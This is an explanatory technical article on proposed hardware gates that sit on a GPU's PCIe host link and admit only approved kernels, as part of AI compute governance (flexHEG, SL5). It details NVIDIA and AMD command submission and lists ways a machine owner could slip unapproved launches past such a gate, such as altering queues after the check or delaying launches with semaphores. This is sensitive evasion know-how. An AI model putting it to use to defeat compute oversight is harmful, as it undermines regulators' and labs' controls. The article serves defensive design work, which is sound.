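# Checking GPU command queues and DMA traffic at the host link to control which kernels run

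## What is an admission gate at the host link, and why has it been proposed?

An admission gate is a proposed security device for the chips that train and run AI models. It is a small trusted processor on the connection between a chip and the computer that controls it, and it lets only pre-approved programs start on the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the design behind the idea, a processor that all of a chip's data and instructions have to pass through.

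Accelerators are chips that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Most of those in AI data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. An accelerator relies on a host, the server's CPU with its memory and software, to prepare work and send it over. The work consists of kernels, programs that run on the GPU and typically carry out one operation each, such as multiplying two matrices. (They are unrelated to the operating system kernel, the core of Linux or Windows.) Developers rarely write kernels by hand. A framework such as PyTorch breaks a model into operations and picks kernels for them. The driver, host software that usually comes from the chip's maker, then turns the framework's requests into commands for the GPU.

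The host link connects the host to the accelerator. It is usually PCIe, a standard that carries traffic in packets, each with a header that gives its type, sender and address. The CPU can control the GPU by reading and writing special addresses, which is called memory-mapped input/output (MMIO). The GPU can also read or write the host's memory without the CPU copying anything, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A gate has to follow traffic in both directions because the GPU fetches much of its work itself. On NVIDIA GPUs, commands are stored in a memory area called the pushbuffer, and the host writes to a "doorbell" register to announce them. Admission is the gate's decision to let a piece of work start, made before the work runs.

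### The flexHEG proposal and its interlock

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, building on a concept by their co-author David Dalrymple. They were concerned with competition between states, in which governments may be willing to limit dangerous AI development only if they can be sure that their rivals do the same. Inspections thorough enough to verify this could expose national secrets, and the major powers would struggle to find an outside inspector they all trust. Petrie and colleagues instead propose hardware next to the chip that would check compliance locally and report only the conclusion, for instance that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation.

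The design consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules. It is separate from the accelerator so that it can be small, simple and open source, and so that outsiders can audit it without learning the chip maker's secrets. The enclosure protects both the guarantee processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors tell afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one wipes the secret keys or permanently disables the chip when opened.

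Petrie and Aarne propose a variant they call the interlock, in which the guarantee processor has direct access to the main data path. A guarantee processor outside that path could still measure power use, or read the accelerator's memory by DMA from a spare PCIe slot. They propose the interlock because an attacker may be able to feed false readings to a processor outside the path, and such a processor cannot block traffic.

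Proponents of the interlock claim two advantages. First, because all data and instructions must enter through the interlock, it can reliably monitor that flow, control it, or both. Second, designers can treat the accelerator as a "black box". They need to understand and trust less of the chip's internals, so they can adapt the interlock to new accelerators faster and ask the makers for less information.

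The drawback is that the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne report that the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the host link. By this measure, the host link is the easiest of the three to guard.

For an interlock that third parties could build, Petrie and Aarne would start with the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, rather than the host link. The guarantee processor could then monitor data moving between servers. But the CPU sends kernels to the accelerators in its own server without using that network, so a device that approves kernels must also cover the host link.

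### Approving kernels and the black box

The black-box claim holds for much of what an interlock might do. An interlock can encrypt outgoing data and use the keys to control which other accelerators can read it, without knowing what the data means. It can also cut an accelerator off entirely without any knowledge of the accelerator's commands. For example, Petrie and colleagues describe a guarantee processor that blocks its chip unless the owner regularly installs a firmware update, perhaps every three months.

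To approve some kernels and block others, the gate has to pick each launch out of the surrounding traffic and work out which code it will start. The commands that carry this information use a private format that the chip's maker designed for its own driver and can change in the next generation of chips. A gate built for NVIDIA GPUs would not work on Google's accelerators. Controlling individual kernels therefore gives up much of what made the black box attractive, which was that it could be adapted quickly to new chips with little help from the maker.

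The gate also depends on the accelerator being trustworthy, because the gate monitors what enters the chip, not what the chip does with it. Petrie and Aarne write that a guarantee processor could treat the kernels as an accurate record of the computation, provided that the accelerator follows its instructions faithfully and the processor can reliably monitor which instructions arrive.

For accelerators that cannot be trusted in this way, the proposal is recomputation: the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results. Ideally, it would have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, enough to double-check one of the chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors (parallel cores). Recomputation does not require reading the private command format, but it does require a declaration of what each operation was supposed to be. Because it also needs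 a finished result to compare, it can expose a forbidden computation but cannot keep one from starting. A device built without knowledge of the accelerator's internals can therefore check work afterwards or stop all work, but to stop one particular kernel, it has to read the commands and rely on the chip to obey them.

### What the owner can do

The adversary is the machine's owner, or anyone who has taken over the owner's software. This adversary controls the operating system, the driver and the timing of traffic on the link. They can discard NVIDIA's driver and write commands by hand, including commands that no normal driver would produce. They can also change the contents of memory after the gate reads it but before the GPU does. Petrie and Aarne warn that mistimed checks could open vulnerabilities. They add that strict timing rules also have a downside if they rule out asynchronous operations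 that are hard to check but make developers more efficient.

The threat model assumes that the gate, the accelerator's hardware and the enclosure around them are sound. The assumption about the enclosure is generous. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Making the assumption anyway separates the question of whether checking commands works from the question of whether the enclosure can be defeated. If checking commands fails even inside a perfect enclosure, better enclosures will not fix it.

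How hard the owner will try depends on the setting. A company that wants to evade domestic regulation has to work quietly, with a few trusted employees, and avoid leaving traces that an inspector might find. A state that openly breaks a treaty could put thousands of experts to work on finding a flaw. Physical attacks take time and equipment for every device, whereas a flaw in the guarantee logic might be exploitable across a state's entire fleet of accelerators. A mistake in how the gate reads GPU commands would be a flaw of this kind.

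### Recording a launch or blocking it

After reading a launch, a gate can record it so that someone can check later what ran, or block it before it runs.

Of the two, recording is much easier, because a recorder can fall a little behind the traffic without harm. The developer could give the log to auditors, release it after a delay that protects recent secrets, or keep it on site and open it only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running improved classifiers over old logs, so that anyone who cheats in secret has to worry about detection methods that do not exist yet. Recording needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, and a false alarm leads to an inquiry without stopping the work.

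A gate that blocks kernel launches has to decide on each one while it waits, using only the information available at that moment, and a wrong refusal halts legitimate work. If the owner is willing to break the rules openly, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator when the enclosure is forced open. Otherwise, the owner could remove the gate and keep using the accelerator.

In return, blocking offers a guarantee about future use, which a record cannot provide. For example, a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can prove which software it is running, can sign a credible record of a training run. But as Petrie and Aarne point out, this does not prevent the owner from running other software that has no guarantees built in on the same hardware.

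Their own research plan leans towards recording. They recommend that ambitious projects focus on dynamic logging, in which the developer's system declares each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor checks and stores the declarations. The nearest thing to admission in their report is static declaration, in which the developer fully describes the computation in advance and the guarantee processor analyses the description before anything runs. This suits work that follows a fixed course, but not mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text to different parts of the network depending on its content.

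### Execution integrity in the SL5 standard

A firmer demand for blocking comes from efforts to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, introduced the term "Security Level 5" for AI systems that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for this level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI labs, government and data-centre operators.

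One requirement is execution integrity, which means that only authorised code may run on the accelerators that handle protected weights. The accelerators must verify a cryptographic signature before they execute any code, including the chip's firmware and the "operator binaries" that make up a workload, which on a GPU are the kernels. The weights sit in isolated enclaves within the lab's network, and all code must be tested and signed before it enters one. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside the enclaves, and experiments that AI models write and run themselves must take place elsewhere on the network.

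Signing individual kernels does not prevent composition attacks, in which a compromised host runs approved operations in a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible defences. Firmware on the accelerator could check that operations run in an approved order. Or the lab could allow only fused kernels, which combine many small operations in one program, after verifying that these leak nothing either alone or in combination.

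Composition is just as much of a problem for a gate that enforces rules on AI development. If the list of approved kernels includes general-purpose ones, the owner can combine them into many different workloads. Petrie and Aarne observe that an accelerator viewed in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, whatever the larger job is.

Current chips do not meet the SL5 requirement. On Blackwell GPUs, Thiergart and colleagues write, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host's CPU, so the accelerator does not control them. Commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and no current product prevents composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does better in theory. It leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system, lets the accelerator control access to its own memory, and has firmware check the sequence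 of tasks. But such features take years to develop, and customers have to press for them while a vendor is still planning the architecture.

The delay is an argument for a gate, since a separate device might supply some of the checks to chips that lack them. It would still be a substitute for the design Thiergart and colleagues propose, which puts the check inside the accelerator and keeps data encrypted until it arrives there. A gate on the link could not read that data unless it held the keys. The two schemes also give the owner different roles. In SL5 the lab approves its own code and defends itself against thieves and infiltrators, whereas in flexHEG the rules may come from a regulator or a group of states, and the lab may be the party trying to get around them.

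### The four tasks of a gate

Whoever writes the list of approved kernels, a gate that enforces it has four tasks. The owner needs to defeat only one of them.

1. See the launch. Every route by which work can reach the accelerator has to pass through the gate, including traffic that the GPU fetches for itself.
2. Understand it. The gate has to decode the commands well enough to tell a launch from a data transfer or a change of settings, and to read them exactly as the GPU will.
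3. Identify the code. A launch points to an address in memory, and the owner may have put anything there. The gate needs proof that the code at that address is an approved kernel.
4. Stop it in time. The gate has to hold an unapproved launch back before the GPU begins to execute it, and make sure that the owner cannot alter an approved one between the check and the start.

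## How does a kernel launch travel from a program to the GPU?

A program starts a kernel on an NVIDIA GPU with one call to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface for its GPUs. A kernel runs as many parallel threads, which form blocks, and the blocks form a grid. According to the documentation of Vulkan, another GPU programming interface, a CUDA launch specifies a handle to the function, the size of the grid, the size of each block, an amount of shared memory (fast memory shared by the threads of one block) and the kernel's parameters. The handle refers to code that the program loaded earlier, so the launch itself does not include the kernel's code.

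The driver that handles this call has two parts. The user-space driver runs inside the program's own process, and NVIDIA keeps its source code private. The other part runs inside the operating system kernel, and NVIDIA open-sourced it in 2022. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) uses the open part to capture the commands that the closed part produces, which a gate would have to read.

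### The four writes that submit work

A program needs a channel, which is a queue of GPU work with its own state and address space, before it can launch anything. Commands in the channel use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical addresses using the channel's page table.

In its published hardware manual for Volta, a GPU generation from 2017, NVIDIA lists four steps for submitting work to a channel:

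1. The driver writes methods into the pushbuffer. A method is one GPU command, made up of an address, like that of a register, and a 32-bit value to write there.
2. The driver adds an entry to the GPFIFO, a ring of 8-byte entries. The entry gives the address and length of the new stretch of pushbuffer, which NVIDIA calls a segment.
3. The driver advances GP_PUT, an index that marks how far the ring now contains valid entries.
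4. The driver writes the channel's number to the doorbell register.

GP_PUT sits in USERD, a 512-byte block of memory for each channel, and is the only value there that starts work. USERD exists because the user-space driver may not touch the rest of the channel's state, which the GPU saves in a privileged area called RAMFC whenever it switches to another channel. USERD also holds progress indicators such as GP_GET, the index of the next entry that the GPU will process. According to NVIDIA, overwriting these indicators does not affect the GPU's operation.

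The operating system kernel does its work before the four steps and takes no part in them. It creates the channel, fills in the page table and maps the doorbell register into the program's address space, so that an ordinary memory write by the program goes straight to the GPU. It also maintains the runlist, the list of channels that take turns on the GPU. Channel numbers in the runlist have 12 bits, enough for 4,096 channels. The program can then launch GPU kernels for hours without a system call, which saves the time of switching in and out of the operating system kernel at every launch.

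Microsoft has been developing the same arrangement for Windows and says it is meant to let programs submit work with low latency, without the operating system's part of the driver being involved or aware. A driver can ask to be notified of each submission, but Microsoft advises against doing so often because the extra round trip would defeat the purpose. Windows can still disconnect a queue by pointing its doorbell address at a dummy page, which stops new work from reaching the GPU but doesn't reveal what the work was.

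A check in the operating system's normal call path would therefore miss ordinary launches. A gate on the host link is better placed to catch them, because the doorbell write has to cross the link as MMIO whether or not the operating system is involved.

### From the doorbell to the engines

The doorbell write marks the channel as having work pending. When the channel's turn comes in the runlist, the PBDMA (pushbuffer DMA engine) reads GP_PUT from USERD and compares it with GP_GET. If there are new entries, the PBDMA fetches them, computes where each segment starts and ends, and reads the commands. It then passes the commands to the engine that executes them. The compute engine runs kernels, and the copy engine moves data.

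The value written to the doorbell contains nothing about the work except the channel number. If a program rings the doorbell without adding an entry, the GPU checks the channel, finds nothing new and moves on to the next one. One ring can also cover many entries. The PBDMA reads GP_PUT only when it gets to the channel, which can be after the doorbell write, so the amount of work that starts depends on the value of GP_PUT at that time. An owner could ring the doorbell for one approved launch and then add a second before the PBDMA reads GP_PUT. A gate that examined the queue only at the doorbell write would miss the second launch.

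The GPU reports completion through semaphores, which are agreed locations in memory. At the end of a sequence of commands, the driver adds a "release", which makes the GPU write a given value to a given address. As Yan and colleagues explain, the engines execute the commands in order, so once the value appears, everything before it has finished. The program's CPU code can wait by checking the location repeatedly. The GPU can also write a timestamp in nanoseconds next to the value. CUDA's event timer subtracts one such timestamp from another.

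The *Hardware docs* for Mesa, an open-source collection of GPU drivers, explain that semaphores can also delay execution according to the value in a memory location. NVIDIA's *clb06f.h*, a file in the open driver that defines the channel format for the Maxwell generation of 2014, includes an "acquire" operation alongside the release. An owner could put an acquire in front of an approved launch and choose when to write the value that lets it proceed. The owner could therefore delay the start of the kernel for as long as they liked after the gate's check.

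### Capturing the commands

Because a submission involves no system call, Yan and colleagues had no natural point to intercept it. Reading the buffers at regular intervals would have missed some submissions and caught others half-written. They needed to stop the driver when it committed a batch of commands, which it does by writing to the doorbell.

The user-space driver still has to ask the operating system's part of the driver to map the doorbell into its address space. Yan and colleagues modified the function that handles this request to also set a watchpoint, a CPU feature that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen address. Each write to the doorbell then paused the user-space driver and handed control to their code.

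At first they could not tell which channel the driver was signaling, because the doorbell register always returned zero when read. This is consistent with NVIDIA's manual, which marks the register as write-only. They then mapped an ordinary page of memory, called a shadow page, in place of the real doorbell. The driver's write went to this page, where their code could read the channel number.

To find the commands, they looked up the channel number in the open driver's records, which gave the physical locations of USERD and RAMFC. USERD contained GP_PUT, and RAMFC contained the address of the GPFIFO ring. They used these values to calculate the address of the newest entry, translated that address with the GPU page table, and read the entry. It contained the address of the pushbuffer segment, which they translated the same way to read the segment. After decoding the commands, their code copied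 the channel number to the real doorbell, and the GPU started work.

The tool worked almost like an admission gate, in that it held each submission, read it completely and then released it, but it had no rule for refusing one. It also relied on an honest host. It found the channel from the driver's records, followed the page table using the CPU, and depended on nobody altering the buffers during the pause. An owner who controls the operating system could remove the watchpoint, or change the pushbuffer from another CPU core after the tool had read it.

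Yan and colleagues also bypassed CUDA by writing commands directly into the pushbuffer and the GPFIFO and ringing the doorbell, and the GPU carried out the commands. To measure data transfer speed, they submitted a whole benchmark once as a single segment containing warm-up copies, measured copies and the semaphores to time them. The experiment confirms that an owner can do without NVIDIA's driver and that a single doorbell write can start a long program of operations.

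### Decoding a captured submission

The example that Yan and colleagues print is a 64 MB copy, which they captured on an A40, a data-centre GPU from the 2020 Ampere generation. The copy contains no kernel launch, but it passes through the same GPFIFO and uses the same command format as a launch.

The GPFIFO ring starts at address 0x20021b000. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) The new entry is at 0x20021b008, 8 bytes further on, so it is in the second slot. Its value is 0x00003e0202600020. The lower 32 bits, 0x02600020, give most of the segment's address. The upper 32 bits, 0x00003e02, divide as follows under NVIDIA's definitions:

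```
0      000000000000000001111   1       0           00000010
sync   length                  level   privilege   top of address
```

The length field is binary 1111, or 15. It counts 4-byte words, so the segment is 60 bytes long. The last eight bits are the highest bits of the address, so the full address is 0x202600020. The field definitions come from the Maxwell file, and Maxwell is at least two hardware generations older than the A40, but the length matches the 15 words that the capture tool counted. envytools' *DMA submission to FIFOs on NV4*, a reverse-engineered description of older NVIDIA GPUs, gives the same positions for the address and the length.

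The level bit is set here. NVIDIA labels this setting "subroutine" and envytools calls it "not main". It marks a segment that lies outside the channel's main buffer and affects how the GPU reports its progress. A gate that parsed this bit as the lowest bit of the length would read 31 words instead of 15 and treat whatever followed the segment in memory as commands.

At the segment's address, the first word is 0x20048100. NVIDIA's manual divides it into these fields:

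```
001    0000000000100   100          0          000100000000
type   count           subchannel   reserved   address
```

Type 001 is an "incrementing" header. It announces a run of values, each for the next method address after the last. The count is 4, so four values follow. The subchannel, which selects the engine, is 4. On this channel it leads to the copy engine. The method address is 0x100, counted in 4-byte words, which is 0x400 in bytes. The first nine words of the segment describe the copy:

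| Word | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x20048100 | Header: four methods, starting at byte address 0x400 |
| 1 | 0x00007fa8 | Source address, upper 32 bits |
| 2 | 0x20000000 | Source address, lower 32 bits |
| 3 | 0x00007fa8 | Destination address, upper 32 bits |
| 4 | 0x0e000000 | Destination address, lower 32 bits |
| 5 | 0x20018106 | Header: one method, at byte address 0x418 |
| 6 | 0x04000000 | Length: 67,108,864 bytes, or 64 MB |
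| 7 | 0x200180c0 | Header: one method, at byte address 0x300 |
| 8 | 0x00000182 | Start the copy, with these settings |

The source address is thus 0x7fa820000000 and the destination 0x7fa80e000000. Yan and colleagues found that the driver uses the same virtual addresses on the GPU as in the program's own process, so it can put a program's pointers into commands unchanged. (For copies below 24 KB to the GPU, the driver puts the data itself in the pushbuffer.)

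### Where a decoder can go wrong

This segment was easy to decode because its starting point was known. Nothing in a word marks it as a header or a value. Word 2 of the example, 0x20000000, is half of an address, but it could also be read as a valid header with a count of zero, which the GPU ignores. According to NVIDIA's manual, a word cannot be classified without following the pushbuffer from the beginning or from a word whose role is already known. A header can also come at the end of one segment with its values in the next, so a gate would have to remember, for every channel, where in a command the previous segment stopped.

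The engine that a subchannel number selects also depends on the channel's runlist. On a runlist for graphics and compute work, subchannel 1 selects the compute engine and subchannel 4 selects a copy engine. On other runlists, the GPU ignores the number and sends the methods to whichever engine the runlist serves. The gate therefore needs to identify each channel's runlist, which the operating system assigns when it sets up the channel.

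Older encodings add to the work. The Maxwell file still defines a legacy header in which the count starts at bit 18 instead of bit 16, and envytools reports that the newer GPUs it covers accept both forms. NVIDIA's table of command types for Volta omits the legacy form but includes commands that set a "subdevice mask". Programs once used such masks to share one pushbuffer between several GPUs, and each GPU skipped the commands meant for the others. On a GPU that applies the mask, an owner could use it to skip commands that the gate had taken into account.

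A gate's designers could not settle all these questions from documentation alone. NVIDIA describes how Blackwell GPUs switch between graphics and compute work, but Mesa's developers did not see that behaviour in their tests. They suspect the documentation is wrong or does not apply to their case. The discrepancy concerns timing and would probably not let a forbidden kernel through, but it means a gate's decoder would need testing against each chip it guards.

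How much of that testing a new generation would require depends on the layer. Yan and colleagues tested only one GPU, but they argue that the submission steps stay the same across generations and that adapting their tool requires only a different header file. Two files in the open-source Linux driver nouveau support this. NVIDIA's *chan506f.c* (2025) and NVIDIA's *chanc36f.c* (2025) write GP_PUT at the same position in USERD for GPU generations about a decade apart. But the copy of NVIDIA's open driver hosted by DragonFly BSD, an operating system project, has separate channel definitions for generations from Kepler (2012) to Hopper (2022), so a gate would still need the right set for each chip. It would also need more than command names, because when Yan and colleagues decoded launches of CUDA graphs, they found many commands whose names appear in the open files but whose meaning NVIDIA has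 not published.

### What a kernel launch adds

A copy needs only two addresses, a length and a few settings, which all fit in the pushbuffer. A kernel launch needs more information, and NVIDIA GPUs keep most of it in a separate launch descriptor, which NVIDIA calls the QMD. Commands in the pushbuffer give the compute engine the descriptor's address and then trigger the launch.

The code of an open-source emulator for the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an NVIDIA chip, defines an early version of the descriptor (yuzu Emulator Project, 2018). This version, for the compute engine introduced with Kepler, is 64 words, or 256 bytes, long. Its fields include the start of the program, the size of the grid in three dimensions and the amount of shared memory. The patent application *Compute Task State Encapsulation* describes a similar structure more generally, with parameters that set up the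 multiprocessor, schedule the task and control its execution.

The descriptor also supplies the kernel's arguments. Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, an engineering article, describes a small kernel with three pointers and a size as arguments. The compiled code reads them from a reserved region of constant memory, which the GPU fills according to the QMD. The same region contains the grid and block dimensions. Two launches of the same approved kernel can therefore process different data while differing only in their arguments.

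On Kepler-style engines, the descriptor gives the program start as an offset from a base address. The driver sets that base address with a separate method and need not repeat it before every launch. A gate therefore could not identify the code about to run from the descriptor alone. It would also have to track every command that changes the channel's base address. If it missed one, it would compute the wrong program address from the offset.

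The GPU itself can also change the contents of the descriptor. In *Question on MME and Compute Subchannel in Kepler+*, an exchange on the nouveau mailing list, Sahmkow and Mirkin (2020) discussed launches whose grid size is not known in advance. Mirkin explained that the descriptor sits in memory and that a driver can use a GPU command to overwrite the grid dimensions shortly before the launch. This is legitimate when one kernel's results determine how much work the next one has, but the same command could presumably overwrite the program start too. A gate would have to work out the effect of every earlier write to the descriptor, or forbid such writes and break the programs that rely on them.

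The launch descriptor (QMD) has also changed more than the GPFIFO. Mirkin recalled that Pascal, the 2016 generation, introduced a new one, though he was not certain of the generation. When *nvk*'s developers added compute support for Ampere to Mesa's open-source NVIDIA driver, they used a third version of the QMD. They noted that Ampere did not require it, which suggests that the chip also accepts an older version. They considered it more important that Ampere needed a different method to trigger the launch. A gate that watched only for the old method would have let every Ampere launch through, unless it refused commands it did not recognise.

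### AMD's dispatch packet

AMD's GPUs can take launches in a publicly documented format called AQL (Architected Queuing Language). Each launch is a single 64-byte packet in a queue. Google's Fuchsia operating system project hosts a copy of Mesa's AMD driver that lists the main fields. They give the size of each workgroup (AMD's term for a block), the size of the grid and the amounts of memory the kernel needs. Two 64-bit addresses follow, one for the kernel object, which describes the code, and one for the arguments.

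The fixed packet size removes much of the decoding problem, because every packet starts at a multiple of 64 bytes from the start of the queue and a gate can read any one of them without having followed the queue from the beginning. An AQL launch packet also contains the address of the kernel object. To find the code for a Kepler-type NVIDIA launch, the gate has to go from the doorbell to USERD, then to the GPFIFO entry, the pushbuffer and the launch descriptor, and then add the base address from an earlier command.

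A gate could also rewrite a packet more easily than a stream of commands, for example to point it to a protected copy of the kernel. Such changes would need care because some kernels would read the altered packet. According to AMD's ROCm documentation, a kernel can get the address of its own dispatch packet and read the packet while running.

AQL makes the launch and the address of its code much easier to find, but nothing in the packet proves what code is stored at that address. The arguments are also in memory, where the owner can change them after the gate has read the packet.

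## What can the gate see on the link, and what must it reconstruct?

The queues, commands and descriptors used to launch a kernel are stored partly in the host's memory and partly in the GPU's. The gate can observe only what crosses the link between them, and it must reconstruct the rest from earlier traffic.

Three kinds of PCIe packet matter here. A memory write carries an address and data, and the sender does not wait for an answer. A read request carries an address, a length and a tag, which is a short number that identifies the request. The reply, called a completion, carries the data and repeats the tag but not the full address, so the gate has to store every open request to determine where the data came from.

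### A launch as PCIe packets

On their A40 server, Yan and colleagues found the GPFIFO ring in GPU memory and the pushbuffer in host memory. A launch on such a machine goes as follows:

1. The driver writes commands into the pushbuffer. Nothing crosses the link.
2. The driver adds an entry to the GPFIFO. An 8-byte write crosses to GPU memory.
3. The driver advances GP_PUT. A write crosses if USERD is in GPU memory. If USERD is in host memory, the GPU has to read the new value across the link later.
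4. The driver rings the doorbell. A write containing the channel number crosses to a GPU register.
5. The GPU reads the new GPFIFO entry from its own memory. Nothing crosses.
6. The GPU sends read requests for the pushbuffer, and replies carrying the commands come back.

The gate thus receives the address and length of the commands in a write, and the commands themselves later, in replies to reads.

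Older NVIDIA GPUs probably worked in a similar way. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded the PCIe traffic of three of them with a protocol analyser to show that an eavesdropper could steal an AI model. They kept only the GPU's read requests and the replies, and still found the launch commands.

But rings and pushbuffers can also sit in GPU memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100's confidential computing mode, which encrypts traffic between a protected virtual machine and the GPU. In this mode, the driver moves many of the rings and pushbuffers into a protected part of GPU memory. An owner who writes commands by hand could also put a pushbuffer in GPU memory. The commands would then cross the link as ordinary writes, perhaps hours before the launch, and no reply would carry them at launch time. The gate would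 have to either keep a copy of everything the host had written to GPU memory or refuse GPFIFO entries that point there.

### Finding commands in the traffic

Packet headers are of little help in identifying kernel launches. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a device on the link that filters packets by type, sender, receiver and address range. A rule might let only one virtual machine write to a given range, for example. Such rules control who may write where, but they cannot pick out a launch, because the headers of a command fetch and a read of training data differ only in the address. To tell them apart, the gate needs the addresses that hold commands. ccAI relies on helper software in a protected virtual machine to locate the sensitive data, but a gate that guards against the machine's owner cannot rely on the owner's software for this.

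Commands are also a small part of the traffic. When Zhu and colleagues classified one image with a small digit-recognition network, the capture contained 1,077,756 data packets after filtering, of which about 20,000, or 2%, were useful for reconstructing the model.

The attackers found launches by searching for known byte patterns. On the Kepler generation, the pattern ended in the bytes 6D 20 48 60, which the GPU would read in reverse order as the word 0x6048206D. Under NVIDIA's field layout, this is an ordinary header that announces 72 values for one method on subchannel 1. Because the pattern includes that count, it would not match a launch written with a different one. The search worked because the software under attack didn't try to hide its launches. A gate can't rely on that, so it has to decode the whole stream.

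Zhu and colleagues took 5 to 17 minutes to reconstruct a model from a recording. Hardware can match patterns far faster. *Dryas* (2026) presents a filter that picks out chosen sequences of messages at 30 GiB per second on the link between a CPU and an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. However, the filter is meant for debugging, where it is acceptable to miss a message that nobody thought to search for.

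### Split and reordered replies

When a device requests more data in one read than fits in one packet, the other side sends several replies, as AMD's *Completion Packets* (2022) explains. The data must be split at multiples of 64 or 128 bytes, depending on the system, according to the engineering article *PCIe read completion reordering and how it reduces bandwidth efficiency*. Intel gives the example of a 192-byte read in a system with 64-byte boundaries, where the data can arrive as one packet, as three 64-byte packets, or as one 64-byte and one 128-byte packet in either order.

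When the host's hardware splits a reply into packets, a command and its value can end up in different packets. The pushbuffer segment that Yan and colleagues printed starts at an address ending in 020, so its first eight words end at a 64-byte boundary. The last of those words is the header of the method that starts the copy, and the next word, 0x00000182, is its value. If the hardware split the reply at that boundary, the second packet would begin with the value, and the gate couldn't interpret it without the first packet.

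According to Intel's *Arria V Avalon-ST Interface for PCIe Solutions User Guide* (2020), replies to one read must arrive in address order, but replies to different reads may overtake each other. Zhu and colleagues therefore merged the replies that shared a tag, then sorted the results into the order of the original requests. Switches may reorder the requests too, so the gate should sit directly next to the GPU, where it receives them in the order the GPU sent them.

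Even that order does not show what the GPU will execute. A pushbuffer segment can contain a command that ends the segment early, and NVIDIA warns that the GPU may already have requested the rest by then. The gate will therefore see some commands that never run.

The gate needs a small amount of memory to reassemble the replies. Efinix's *Managing Outbound NP Outstanding Requests and Completion Responses (Endpoint)* describes a PCIe controller that allows 128 open reads of up to 4,096 bytes each. Together, these reads can return up to 512 KiB of data in as many as 8,320 packets.

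### What the gate has to remember

To recognise a command fetch, the gate needs a running model of every channel. NVIDIA's *GPU Instance RAM (RAMIN)*, part of the Volta manual, shows that the driver can place much of this state in either memory:

| State | What the gate needs it for | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Channel number | To find the queue that has new work | The doorbell write |
| Runlist | To find the engine that will receive the commands | GPU or host memory |
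| Instance block (the channel's saved state) | To find the GPFIFO ring and the page tables | GPU or host memory |
| GP_PUT | To find the end of the valid GPFIFO entries | USERD, in GPU or host memory |
| GPFIFO entries | To find each pushbuffer segment and its length | GPU memory on the A40 |
| GPU page tables | To match addresses in commands with addresses in packets | Top level in GPU or host memory |
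| Position in the current command | To tell a header from a value | The gate's own decoder |

To change state in GPU memory, the host has to send a write across the link, and the gate can use that write to update its own copy. The host can change state in its own memory without producing a packet, so the gate sees the new value only when the GPU reads it. The gate also has to be running from the moment the GPU is reset, because it cannot reconstruct writes that it missed.

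A copy built from the host's writes is complete only if nothing else writes to the same memory. In the Volta manual, NVIDIA states that the GPU's engines can write pushbuffer segments but not GPFIFO entries. But on the H100 in confidential computing mode, Gu and colleagues found channels whose commands set up another channel's GPFIFO entries and GP_PUT entirely inside GPU memory. A gate that recorded only host writes would miss those entries.

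### Bus addresses and GPU addresses

A GPFIFO entry gives the GPU virtual address of a pushbuffer segment. The read request that fetches the segment contains a bus address instead, because the GPU translates the address before sending the request. In the A40 example, the segment is at virtual address 0x202600020. Translation works in pages of at least 4 KiB and leaves the position within the page unchanged, so the bus address also ends in 020, but its other digits can have any value.

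Neighbouring virtual pages can also be far apart in physical memory. Zhu and colleagues had no page tables, so they used a rule of thumb. When the addresses of successive packets jumped, they searched a limited distance ahead for a packet that continued the earlier run. If they found one, they treated the packets in between as noise. If not, they assumed that the command continued at the new address. This worked well enough on a cooperative machine, but an owner who controls the physical layout could arrange pages to mislead such a rule, so the gate needs the real page tables.

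On Volta, the page tables have five levels and cover 49-bit addresses, so one translation can take five lookups. A channel can also have up to 64 extra sets of tables for subcontexts, NVIDIA's name for parts of the channel's workload. The copy engines and the unit that fetches commands use the channel's main tables, while engines that support subcontexts use the extra ones. The same virtual address can therefore point to one memory location when the GPU fetches commands and to another when a kernel runs. A separate setting makes the GPU use the CPU's page tables as well as its own. The CPU's tables are in host memory, where the owner can edit them without the gate detecting it, so a gate would probably have to forbid this setting.

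A full copy of the tables would be large but manageable. An H100's 80 GB of memory holds about 20 million 4 KiB pages. At 8 bytes per entry, the copy would take about 160 MB, or about 10 MB with 64 KiB pages. Mappings of host memory would add to both figures.

Keeping the copy current is harder. NVIDIA's unified memory system moves pages between the host and the GPU while programs run, and every move changes a mapping. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver updates the mappings by putting commands in a pushbuffer that tell a copy engine to write new page-table entries. The GPU fetches these commands like any others, so the gate has to recognise when a copy's destination is a page table and apply the change to its own version. When confidential computing is off, the host can also write to GPU memory directly through a window of PCIe addresses, so the gate has to watch that window for page-table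 changes too.

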